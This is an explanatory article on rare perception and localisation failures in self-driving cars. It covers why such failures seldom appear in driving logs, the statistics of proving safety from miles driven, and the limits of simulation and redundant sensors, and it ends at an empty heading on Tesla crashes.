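# Rare perception and localisation failures in self-driving cars: why driving data seldom contains them and how simulation is used to find them

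## How a self-driving car loses sight of the road or of its own position

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, steers, accelerates and brakes without continuous control by a human driver. Every driving decision depends on two parts of its software. Perception turns sensor data into a description of nearby objects, lanes and signals. Localisation estimates the car's own position and heading, often against a stored map. Either can become less accurate or stop working, gradually or suddenly, and all such losses are called degradation. Most degradation causes no harm. The few cases that end in a collision rarely appear in recordings of real driving, so developers also look for them in simulation.

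### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car senses its surroundings mainly with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera captures colour and fine detail, such as the text on a sign or the state of a traffic light, but software can only infer distance from the geometry of the image. Lidar emits laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the car. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It captures less detail, but it measures speed directly and works in darkness and fog. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that follow from each sensor's physics: strong light interferes with cameras, fog scatters laser pulses, and reflective surroundings send radar waves back along several paths, producing "ghost" objects.

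The car finds its position with other instruments. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which the software adds up to track how far the car has moved since its last good fix. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts. The software can help correct this drift by matching the kerbs, poles and lane markings that the sensors detect to those on a detailed map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the US robotaxi company, describes the map as another input alongside the sensors, particularly helpful in poor visibility.

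*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues, lays out the fairly standard sequence that follows. Perception and localisation fill in a world model, which lists objects with their types, positions and velocities, and includes the state of the car itself. A prediction module estimates where those objects will move, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module converts the path into steering and braking commands. The planner works only from the world model, so if a vehicle is missing from the list, the planner treats that stretch of road as empty.

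These boundaries are less clear in newer systems. Waymo has moved from many specialised modules to a few large models, with a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Some other designs use a single neural network trained to turn camera pixels into steering commands. Such a network still has to detect obstacles and track the road, but it may not contain a list of objects that engineers can inspect.

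### What causes degradation

The meaning of "sensor degradation" varies. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It uses the term mainly for a sensor's slow decline through scratches, grime or bad repairs, though it also mentions temporary dirt and sudden knocks. A wider meaning that also covers brief losses of performance is more useful for rare failures, since sun glare may last a few seconds and leave the hardware unharmed.

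The environment is the most familiar cause. Low sun shining into a camera lens washes out contrast, fog shortens the range of cameras and lidar, and spray from a lorry covers the lens or scatters the lidar's laser. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. All four cars were Teslas running Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes under review failed to detect the poor visibility, or to warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

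Hardware faults arise inside the car. Pixels die, laser diodes weaken, scanning mechanisms wear out, and a jolt can leave a camera pointing slightly away from where the software expects. Firmware errors can also freeze or drop frames. The effects of these faults are hard to predict. When Stowe and colleagues put various treated panels in front of a commercial object-detecting camera, most left its maximum range unchanged, but even the lightest level of shellac stopped it from registering the target car at all in three of four driving manoeuvres. On complete production vehicles, the effects of degraded sensors ranged from a feature shutting down to no visible change, depending on how the system processed the signals and whether another sensor could compensate.

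A car can also fail with every sensor in working order. Perception relies on neural networks trained on examples, and these may fail to register an object, pose or lighting condition that was scarce in training. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports such failures in simulator runs of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In one run, Apollo never detected a deer and hit it. In another, its detection of a pedestrian flickered and became reliable only about half a second before the collision.

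Localisation errors come mainly from outdated maps and poor geometry. Roadworks can shift a lane while the stored map still shows the old one. A tunnel blocks satellite signals, and its uniform walls offer few features to match against the map, so the car falls back on inertial sensors and its position estimate drifts. Tall buildings leave only a narrow strip of sky, and the few satellites within it give a poor position fix. The resulting error can cause the same crash as a missed object. If the estimated heading is off by two degrees, the car places a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead about two metres to one side on the map, mostly in the neighbouring lane. Singh and colleagues note that a busy junction demands more accurate localisation than an empty rural road. The largest position error that is still safe is called the alert limit, and the chance of exceeding it without timely warning is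 called the integrity risk.

Two international standards divide up these causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead laser. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, whether because of glare or the limits of a trained model. The division is not always clear, because causes can combine. Possenti and colleagues put interacting faults in a separate category, with examples such as condensation on a broken lens and a misaligned camera in fog.

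### When an error becomes a crash

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, calls glare, fog and dust "relatively common" in driving. Simple arithmetic explains much of why crashes from these conditions are nevertheless uncommon.

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) towards a stopped vehicle in low sun and has not yet begun to brake. Glare hides the vehicle from the camera, no other sensor detects it, and it is missing from the car's world model for one second. For a case like this, *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared. The car would then need 35 metres to stop, 10 to react and 25 to brake.

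| Gap when the miss begins | Length of the miss | Gap when the vehicle reappears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1 s | 60 m | Car stops with 25 m to spare |
| 54 m | 1 s | 34 m | Collision at about 14 km/h |
| 40 m | 1 s | 20 m | Collision at about 56 km/h |
| 40 m | 0.2 s | 36 m | Car stops with 1 m to spare |

A missed detection lasting one second is harmless at 80 metres but probably injures someone at 40 metres, where one lasting a fifth of a second would be harmless. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by defining a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a driving scenario in which a wrong action leads to a crash, paired with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that action. Errors outside such a scenario may be a nuisance, but they are not part of the safety argument.

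Most self-driving systems include a tracker, which keeps an object in the world model for a while after the detector loses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a stopped-car case in which the tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. Such a tracker would cover nearly all of a one-second miss at ten frames a second, but less than a third of it at thirty. But once the tracker drops an object, recovery takes extra time. In the simulated highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a lead vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

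A detector's overall detection rate is a poor guide to safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied the share of time that a simulated car detected the traffic ahead and the longest gap in detection. The length of the gap affected collisions much more than the share of time did. A car that detected the vehicle ahead only intermittently could still avoid hitting it if the gaps were short.

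Oboril and colleagues put the matter of timing into a formula. The rate of collisions is

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

where λ₁ is the rate of errors that overstate the danger (a false alarm, say), λ₂ is the rate of errors that understate it (a missed vehicle), and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of being in a traffic situation where an error of that type causes a collision. From drone recordings of German motorways they estimated p₂ for car-following at speeds between 80 and 180 km/h. Averaged over speeds it comes to 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would matter.

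The formula is a good first approximation but has two weaknesses. First, it ignores how long each miss lasts, which the paper acknowledges, so one miss of 500 frames counts the same as a hundred misses of five frames each. Counting frames instead of events can change the result a great deal. The 1.4 hours of recordings contained three severe misses spanning 17 frames, which is about twelve misses an hour counted by frame and about two counted by event. Second, the multiplication assumes that misses and dangerous situations occur independently. This may not hold in low sun, because the glare that hides a stopped vehicle from a camera may also be why its driver stopped.

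In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), perception failures add little to the risk of a serious accident because they rarely coincide with a hazard. Most of the risk comes from bad driving decisions made with correct perception. This reassuring result calls for the same caution, because it depends on the small perception-failure probabilities used in the model.

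### Four meanings of "worst case"

People who test self-driving cars use "worst case" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | Question it answers | In the low-sun example |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe outcome | How bad can a single run get? | The stopped vehicle never reappears and the car hits it at 72 km/h |
| Most likely failure | What is the least far-fetched way to crash? | A miss only just long enough, slightly over a quarter of a second from 40 m |
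| Tail of the severity distribution | How bad are the worst few runs? | The average impact speed in, say, the worst one run in 10,000 |
| Overall failure probability | How often does a run fail at all? | The share of low-sun approaches that end in any collision |

The most likely failure is more useful than the most severe one to an engineer deciding what to fix. The most severe failure is the easiest to find, but it is often the least informative, because for almost any car it is an impact at full speed. Which failure is most likely depends on the disturbance model, the probability distribution from which a simulation draws its sensor or position errors. If that model makes long lapses in detection rarer than short ones, the most likely crash will tend to be one that the car only just fails to avoid.

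The overall probability that a car fails can be much higher than the probability of its most likely failure. Suppose the most likely sequence of errors that ends in a crash has a probability of one in a billion per approach. If ten thousand other sequences are about as likely and also end in a crash, the overall failure probability is closer to one in 100,000. Someone deciding whether a car is safe enough for public roads needs that total, but also needs the probability of severe crashes, because a total that counts every collision equally mixes scrapes with deaths. Oboril and colleagues count only collisions with a speed difference above 30 km/h, their threshold for severe or fatal injury. By that rule, the 56 km/h impact in the example is a failure and the 14 km/h one is not.

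The meanings also get mixed within a single calculation. Oboril and colleagues had no data on how fast the missed vehicles were moving, so they assumed that all of them were stationary. This assumption gives a pessimistic bound on the time between collisions, not an estimate of the actual failure rate, and they warn that it over-represents the worst situations.

### Where the evidence comes from

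Driving logs record sensor data, system outputs and vehicle motion from real driving. They show conditions as often as they occur on the road, but observing very rare failures takes an enormous number of miles. In track tests, engineers put a real vehicle through staged conditions that they can repeat, usually in simpler surroundings than a street. Stowe and colleagues, for example, used a single target vehicle with little else in view.

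Log replay feeds recorded sensor data to new software. It is cheap and uses real data, but the data don't change with the new software's actions. If the new software brakes a second later than the old, the next camera frame still comes from where the original car was. Replay can therefore show whether a new detector picks out a stopped vehicle in each recorded frame, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

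Closed-loop simulation removes that limit because the car's actions change what it senses next, and other traffic can react to it. Waymo considers replay alone insufficient for this reason. But the simulator has to generate sensor data, or an object list with plausible errors, for positions where no real car recorded any. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues worked on such simulations at the British company Five. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), they say they expect realism always to limit what this kind of testing can establish.

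## How many miles it takes to observe a rare failure

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to drive a long way and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but the count for rare ones is usually zero, which is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of λ per mile and each failure is independent of the others. The number of failures in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of no failures at all is

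P(0) = e^(−λn)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

A car that has driven a million miles without a failure could still be failing about three times per million miles on average, which is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. At any higher rate, it would drive that far without a failure less than 5% of the time. The same bound applies to simulation, with runs in place of miles.

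Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied an almost identical calculation to the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound on the rate after one death in n miles is 4.74/n. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, almost the same as in 2013.

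Waymo has now driven about that far, and its safety data hub lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate for human drivers. With 200 million miles, the round number in Waymo's August post, the bound would be 1.5. The hub does not list deaths separately because, Waymo says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

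The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it covers every type of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the average. In the RAND Corporation's edition of their paper, Kalra and Paddock point out that excluding motorcycles would lower the human rate and so increase the miles needed. The calculation also assumes that the log contains every failure. That is a fair assumption for deaths but a poor one for harmless failures, which can occur without being logged.

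Some developers want a much stricter standard. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose one death per billion hours, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. They put the necessary distance at 30 billion miles, which is a billion hours at 30 miles per hour. But a car with exactly the target death rate would drive that far without a death about 37% of the time, so a clean record would give only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% takes three times as far, or 90 billion miles.

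### Estimating a rate and showing an improvement

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers, but not that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate the fatality rate and to show an improvement over human drivers, and both distances are far larger. The figures below come from the version in *Transportation Research Part A* and match those in the RAND edition.

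| What the miles would show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

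Estimating a failure rate takes so long because many failures have to happen first. The random variation in a count of x events is about √x, so the relative uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√x. Estimating a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

To show an improvement, the fleet has to drive

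n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

miles, where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring the fleet safer when it isn't. The 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that is real, which statisticians call its power. Without that second term the answer for a 20% improvement falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but a study of that size would overlook the improvement half the time. For an improvement of only 5%, the requirement is 215 billion miles.

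Kalra and Paddock's formula squares the difference between the two rates, so a large improvement takes far fewer miles to show than a small one. If a fleet cut deaths by 80%, it would need about 580 million miles for a better than 80% chance of showing that it beats the human rate. This figure comes from an exact Poisson calculation, because their formula is unreliable for so few deaths. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could cover that distance within a few years. Showing that self-driving cars save lives therefore takes billions of miles only if the improvement is modest.

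The evidence is already strong for more common outcomes. Waymo's hub reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (roughly 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000). *TechSpot's Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers (2026)* describes an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Kalra and Paddock's table, 65 million miles are enough to detect a 20% reduction in crashes, so 50 million are ample to detect a 68% reduction. But these results provide little evidence about how the cars perform in glare or after losing a satellite signal.

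### Dividing the failures by cause

A perception engineer needs to know how often a particular cause leads to a crash. Each cause accounts for only some of the crashes over the same number of miles. Suppose a fleet has the same death rate per mile as human drivers, and low sun causes 1 in 100 of its deaths. The fleet would have one low-sun death about every 9 billion miles. Showing that the true rate is no higher than this would take 27.5 billion miles without such a death.

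The problem is no easier when we consider exposure, meaning how often a vehicle meets a given condition. If 2% of Waymo's miles were in low sun, that would be 5.4 million miles. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 55 per 100 million low-sun miles, or 50 times the overall human rate. A car could be very dangerous in low sun and still have a good overall record.

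This loss of precision is visible in Waymo's own data. Across all crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 79 against roughly 437 expected for human drivers, a large difference. But the numbers are 9 and 13 for head-on crashes and 19 and 30 for secondary crashes, and neither difference is statistically significant. These categories also describe how the vehicles collided, not why. A missed detection and a bad decision can both cause a rear-end collision. Waymo can't adjust its comparison for time of day either, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Adjusting for the height of the sun would need even finer data.

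An overall rate can hide repeated failures in one setting. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The comparison on Waymo's hub covers only surface streets, so freeway incidents would not affect it. Even if it included them, a handful of incidents in one setting would hardly change an average over 271 million miles.

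### New software and old miles

Those 271 million miles include driverless miles from every software release. Waymo explains that separating them by release would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. It also notes that most of the miles are recent, because the fleet has grown, and that safety researchers routinely combine several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining releases is a reasonable way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far. It is less useful for deciding whether the next release is safe, which Waymo assesses separately.

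Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count of miles must restart from zero after even a one-line change to the planning software, because nobody can know that the change has not introduced a new failure. If the latest release accounted for a tenth of Waymo's miles, then by this rule even a record without deaths would give an upper bound of 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

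This goes too far, since most updates leave most of a car's behaviour alone. A developer could instead give the older miles partial weight. Counting them at half, for example, would lower the bound to 2 per 100 million. But the choice of one half would rest on engineering judgement about how much the update changed, which can't be determined from the old mileage. Kalra and Paddock similarly say that cars will probably improve during a test that lasts years, and that this may increase the miles needed to prove them safe.

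Perception software is easier to test than planning software because developers can run a new detector on old recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend doing so after every major update. They argue that a car's driving style has only a minor effect on what its sensors record, and that developers can correct for it by altering the data. However, the recordings contain only conditions that the fleet has already encountered. If a log has three examples of severe glare, a developer who keeps adjusting the detector until it passes all three has learned little about how it will perform on a fourth.

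### Why lasting errors matter most

We have so far treated a failure as a single event, but a perception failure usually takes several errors in a row. In the earlier low-sun example, failing to detect a stopped vehicle for one second could cause a crash. At 20 camera frames per second, the detector would have to miss the vehicle in 20 consecutive frames.

Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 1% of frames, and each miss is independent of the rest. The chance of missing all 20 is

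0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

which means that it would never happen. Now suppose that in one approach in 10,000 the sun shines into the lens and raises the miss rate to 90% for as long as the car is approaching. The chance of a one-second miss becomes

10⁻⁴ × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

or about one approach in 82,000. The glare increases the risk by a factor of about 10³⁵, yet it hardly changes the detector's average miss rate, which rises from 1% to 1.01%.

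The table shows what happens when an engineer improves one part of the problem at a time.

| Change | Average miss rate per frame | Chance of a one-second miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Miss rate without glare falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Glare becomes half as common | 1.00% | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Miss rate in glare falls from 90% to 80% | 1.01% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making the detector ten times better in ordinary light has no effect on the risk, whereas making it modestly better in glare cuts the risk by a factor of ten. That improvement would be almost impossible to notice in the detector's average performance.

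A log of 100,000 such approaches would contain 2 million frames and about 20,000 misses. Only about 180 of those misses would come from the ten or so approaches in glare, and the log would contain about one miss that lasted the full second. An engineer who sampled missed frames at random would spend more than 99% of the time on brief, harmless misses.

Real conditions are less tidy than this. Glare varies in strength, and neighbouring frames look alike even in good light, so misses tend to cluster without any special cause. The general form of the calculation is

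P(one-second miss) = Σ P(condition) × (miss rate in that condition)²⁰

A low miss rate becomes negligible when raised to the twentieth power, so the likelihood of a failure depends on how often the car meets the few conditions in which errors persist, and how badly the detector performs in them. The same is true of localisation, where a drifting position estimate carries its error from one frame to the next.

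### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are also hard to learn from. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) coined the phrase "curse of rarity" for the combination of two difficulties: dangerous events are very rare, and driving involves a huge number of variables, from the weather to other road users' behaviour. Most of the available data therefore contain very little information about the events that matter. In perception, Liu and Feng estimate that ordinary examples outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in many cases. Existing methods for training on unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

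They also have a theorem about what this does to training. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. The direction of each adjustment is called the gradient, and the training software estimates it by averaging over a batch of n examples. Let Y be one example's contribution to the gradient, let B be the set of rare, safety-critical examples, and let A be all the others. The theorem compares two estimates:

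- The standard estimate averages Y over all n examples.
- The filtered estimate sets Y to zero for every example in A, then averages over the same n.

If the ordinary examples in A contribute nothing on average, the standard and filtered estimates are both right on average, but the standard one is noisier. With one further assumption, its variance is at least 1/P(B) times that of the filtered one, where P(B) is the probability that an example is safety-critical. If P(B) is one in a million, including the ordinary examples makes the variance at least a million times larger.

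Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity of the events, which they define as −log₁₀ P(B), so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. This means that the ratio is inversely proportional to P(B), as Liu and Feng (2022) describe it in an earlier version.

Filtering reduces the noise but does not create more examples of the rare event. With batches of 1,000 examples, a one-in-a-million event appears in about one batch in a thousand, and the filtered estimate is zero in all the others. Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/P(B) with filtering and as 1/P(B)² without it. For a one-in-a-million event, that is on the order of a million examples with filtering and a trillion without it.

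How far this applies to perception depends on the two assumptions. One is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Liu and Feng justify this using a different task, training simulated vehicles to drive dangerously around a self-driving car, where safe moments usually contain no useful information. The assumption is less convincing for a detector, because a network trained on millions of examples of stopped vehicles in good light has probably learned something that helps it recognise one in low sun. Liu and Feng say the assumption need not hold exactly, as long as the contribution of ordinary examples is close to zero and far smaller than that of the rare ones.

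The other assumption is that the squared size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is safety-critical. This is plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, and Liu and Feng defend it mainly for that stage. Later, ordinary examples produce small gradients because the network handles them well, while the rare examples it still gets wrong produce large ones. The difference in variance should then be smaller than the theorem's factor.

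Filtering also requires someone to identify the rare examples. The 2022 version warns that a set of crashes alone may not be enough. The set should also include near misses, so that the network can learn how to avoid a crash, and exclude the uneventful minutes before a crash in the same recording.

The safer a system becomes, the fewer failures its engineers have to learn from. A fleet that fails once every million miles would produce about 270 examples over Waymo's roughly 270 million miles. If its engineers use them to make the system ten times safer, the next 270 million miles would produce about 27, and after another tenfold improvement, the same distance would produce two or three. Each tenfold improvement also multiplies by ten the number of miles needed to estimate the failure rate to within 20%.

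Waymo's crash record is good evidence that large safety improvements are possible despite the curse of rarity. Liu and Feng themselves suggest ways around it, including models that generalise better from ordinary driving, and they note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. The curse applies most strongly to the failures that remain once developers have fixed the common ones.

### Can developers multiply the failure rates of separate sensors?

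Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that testing a sensing system for a billion hours is unrealistic, because it would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose building three sensing subsystems that rely on different technologies, testing each one separately, and combining the results mathematically. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three subsystems classify it as safe, so it can miss a danger only if at least two miss it at once.

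Let p be the probability per hour that a subsystem misses a danger. If the subsystems fail independently, the probability that a particular pair fails together is p². There are three pairs, so the chance of a miss by the whole system is at most 3p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence with a factor c, defined so that the probability of two subsystems failing together is at most c × p². They then add the same amount for false alarms, which can also cause crashes if the car brakes hard in fast traffic. The total is

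P(dangerous error) ≤ 6cp²

With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below their target of 10⁻⁹. Testing each subsystem would take on the order of 100,000 hours, or about 3 million miles, instead of a billion hours. If the developer applies the 3/n bound and drives three times as far, each subsystem would need about 300,000 hours, still far less than a billion.

All of this depends on c being small, and the argument that it is small rests on the physics of the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow interfere with both cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors differ, because the camera misses real objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there when its pulses reflect off particles in the air. But fog also shortens the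 range of lidar, so both can miss the same vehicle. The two-out-of-three vote then makes matters worse by overruling the radar that detected the vehicle.

A shared cause can ruin the calculation even if it is extremely rare. Suppose that each subsystem has a total miss rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, as before. But in one hour in a million, the car meets a condition in which each subsystem has a 50% chance of missing a danger. Given that condition, the chance that at least two of the three miss it is also 50%. The whole system's miss rate is therefore at least

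10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true rate is more than 1,600 times that and 500 times the target. In the paper's terms, c is about 2,500.

Separate tests would be unlikely to reveal this. The shared condition accounts for only 5% of each subsystem's misses, and a test of 100,000 hours has a 90% chance of never encountering it. A different voting rule would not solve the problem either. If the car reacted whenever any one subsystem detected a danger, it would miss a danger only when all three failed together, but the miss rate would still be 125 times the target, and the car would brake for every subsystem's false alarms. To meet the target with the original vote, the shared condition would have to occur in less than one hour in 500 million. Confirming that by driving would take about 1.5 billion hours, longer than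 the test the method was supposed to avoid.

Like weather, a localisation error could cause several subsystems to fail together. In Mobileye's proposed design, the software uses the car's position on a map to work out where objects in the camera image are in three dimensions. If the lidar and radar subsystems use the same map position to decide which lane an object is in, one localisation error could make the camera, lidar and radar subsystems all place a stopped vehicle in the wrong lane, even if the sensors work perfectly and share no physical weakness.

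*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach (2020)* argues that developers should judge sensing failures by the redundancy and independence of the whole system, not by one sensor. That is right, but developers must test the sensors together to measure their independence. This is feasible for known causes of failure. For example, weather records show how often dense fog occurs, and a test in fog with every sensor running can measure how often the sensors miss the same object. Such testing takes far less than a billion hours, but it doesn't address shared causes that nobody has thought of.

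## Why driving logs under-record these failures

Driving logs miss many lapses in perception and localisation that end harmlessly but could have warned engineers of a later crash. Some are missing because operators keep their cars off the road in bad conditions. Others are missing because a driver takes over before anyone can see what the car would have done, the car's software doesn't detect the error, or nobody saves the recording.

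### Bad weather that the cars never meet

On 20 May 2026 an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo then halted service in five cities. A week earlier it had recalled 3,791 cars because their software might not stop for flooded lanes. In Texas, Waymo paused service before the forecast storms arrived, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). These pauses are sensible, but they keep heavy rain out of Waymo's logs, and heavy rain degrades cameras and lidar whether or not the road floods.

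A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose fog would make up 1% of a fleet's miles if the cars never stopped for it. The cars fail once every 10,000 miles in fog and once every 10 million miles in clear air. The number of failures per million miles is then

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1

If the operator suspends service often enough to cut fog to 0.05% of miles, the figure becomes

0.0005 × 100 + 0.9995 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15

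The recorded failure rate is seven times lower, although the cars are no better in fog. The lower rate is correct for the service as the company runs it, but would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to keep the cars running in fog. Weather records can show how much fog the fleet avoided, but not how the cars would have performed in it.

The fog in the logs is also unrepresentative. Operators pause driving based on forecasts, which tends to exclude long spells of thick fog, leaving thin patches and the occasional unpredicted bank.

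Snow is scarce in Waymo's logs because the company built up its service mostly in warm cities. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snow and, separately, more than 100 million miles without a human driver. The two totals may not overlap, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but 50,000 miles would be 0.05% of 100 million. By the 3/n bound, even with no failures in 50,000 snowy miles, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 miles. Waymo supplements these miles with track tests and simulation, including the kind of snowfall that New Orleans sees once a century.

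### Takeovers that hide the outcome

When a human driver takes over, the log records the takeover but not what would have happened without it. Statisticians call this censoring. Drivers are more likely to take over when a crash looks likely, so the cases without a takeover are not representative, whereas random takeovers would leave a representative sample.

Suppose a supervised car fails to detect a stopped vehicle for one second on 1,000 occasions, and 200 of these failures would end in a collision if nobody intervened.

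| | Would have crashed | Would have been harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Driver takes over | 198 | 600 | 798 |
| No takeover | 2 | 200 | 202 |

An engineer who looks only at the drives without a takeover finds two crashes in 202 misses, a crash rate of 1%. If no driver ever took over, the car would crash in 20% of misses. Counting all 798 takeovers as crashes would overstate the rate, giving 80%.

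The engineer therefore has to estimate what would have happened without each takeover. In the earlier low-sun example, the car needs 35 metres to stop. If the driver brakes when the stopped vehicle is 60 metres away, the later camera frames are recorded as the car slows down, so the engineer has to simulate the rest of the approach at full speed and assume a duration for the glare. Whether the simulated car crashes may depend mostly on that assumption.

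An automatic fallback can hide a perception failure. If the camera misses a stopped vehicle but a separate radar-based system brakes for it, the log contains a successful stop, and an engineer who counts only crashes will overlook the camera's failure.

### Misses that leave no entry

A log normally includes the list of objects that perception produced. If perception misses a parked lorry and the car passes it safely, the lorry is missing from the list, and nothing in the list prompts the car to brake or its software to flag an error. This is a silent failure, one that the system does not detect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports a similar concern from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, that driverless cars often don't detect that they are in trouble and so don't request help.

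Finding a silent failure requires an independent reference, such as a second sensor or a person who labels the raw video. Software that processes the recording after the drive can also help, because it has access to later frames. A vehicle that was undetectable at 60 metres may be easy to detect at 20 metres, and the software can then infer its earlier position.

The reference can make mistakes, but they should be unrelated to those of the system under test. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in fog, of which the camera misses 100 and the lidar misses 50. An engineer uses the lidar as the reference and calculates the share of lidar-detected vehicles that the camera missed.

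| | Vehicles that both miss | Vehicles that the lidar detects | Of these, missed by the camera | Apparent miss rate of the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 5 | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| Fog causes most of both | 40 | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |

The true miss rate is 10% in both rows. When fog affects both sensors, the engineer underestimates it and cannot tell from these two sensors alone. The calculation leaves out the worst cases, in which neither sensor detects the vehicle.

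Localisation has the same problem. A log contains the car's estimate of its position, not its true position. If the estimate is a metre off and the car follows it smoothly, the log looks like a record of good driving. When a car leaves a tunnel and regains its satellite signal, its estimated position may jump, and the size of the jump shows how far the estimate had drifted. But an error that grows and then fades slowly among tall buildings may never cause a jump.

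### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

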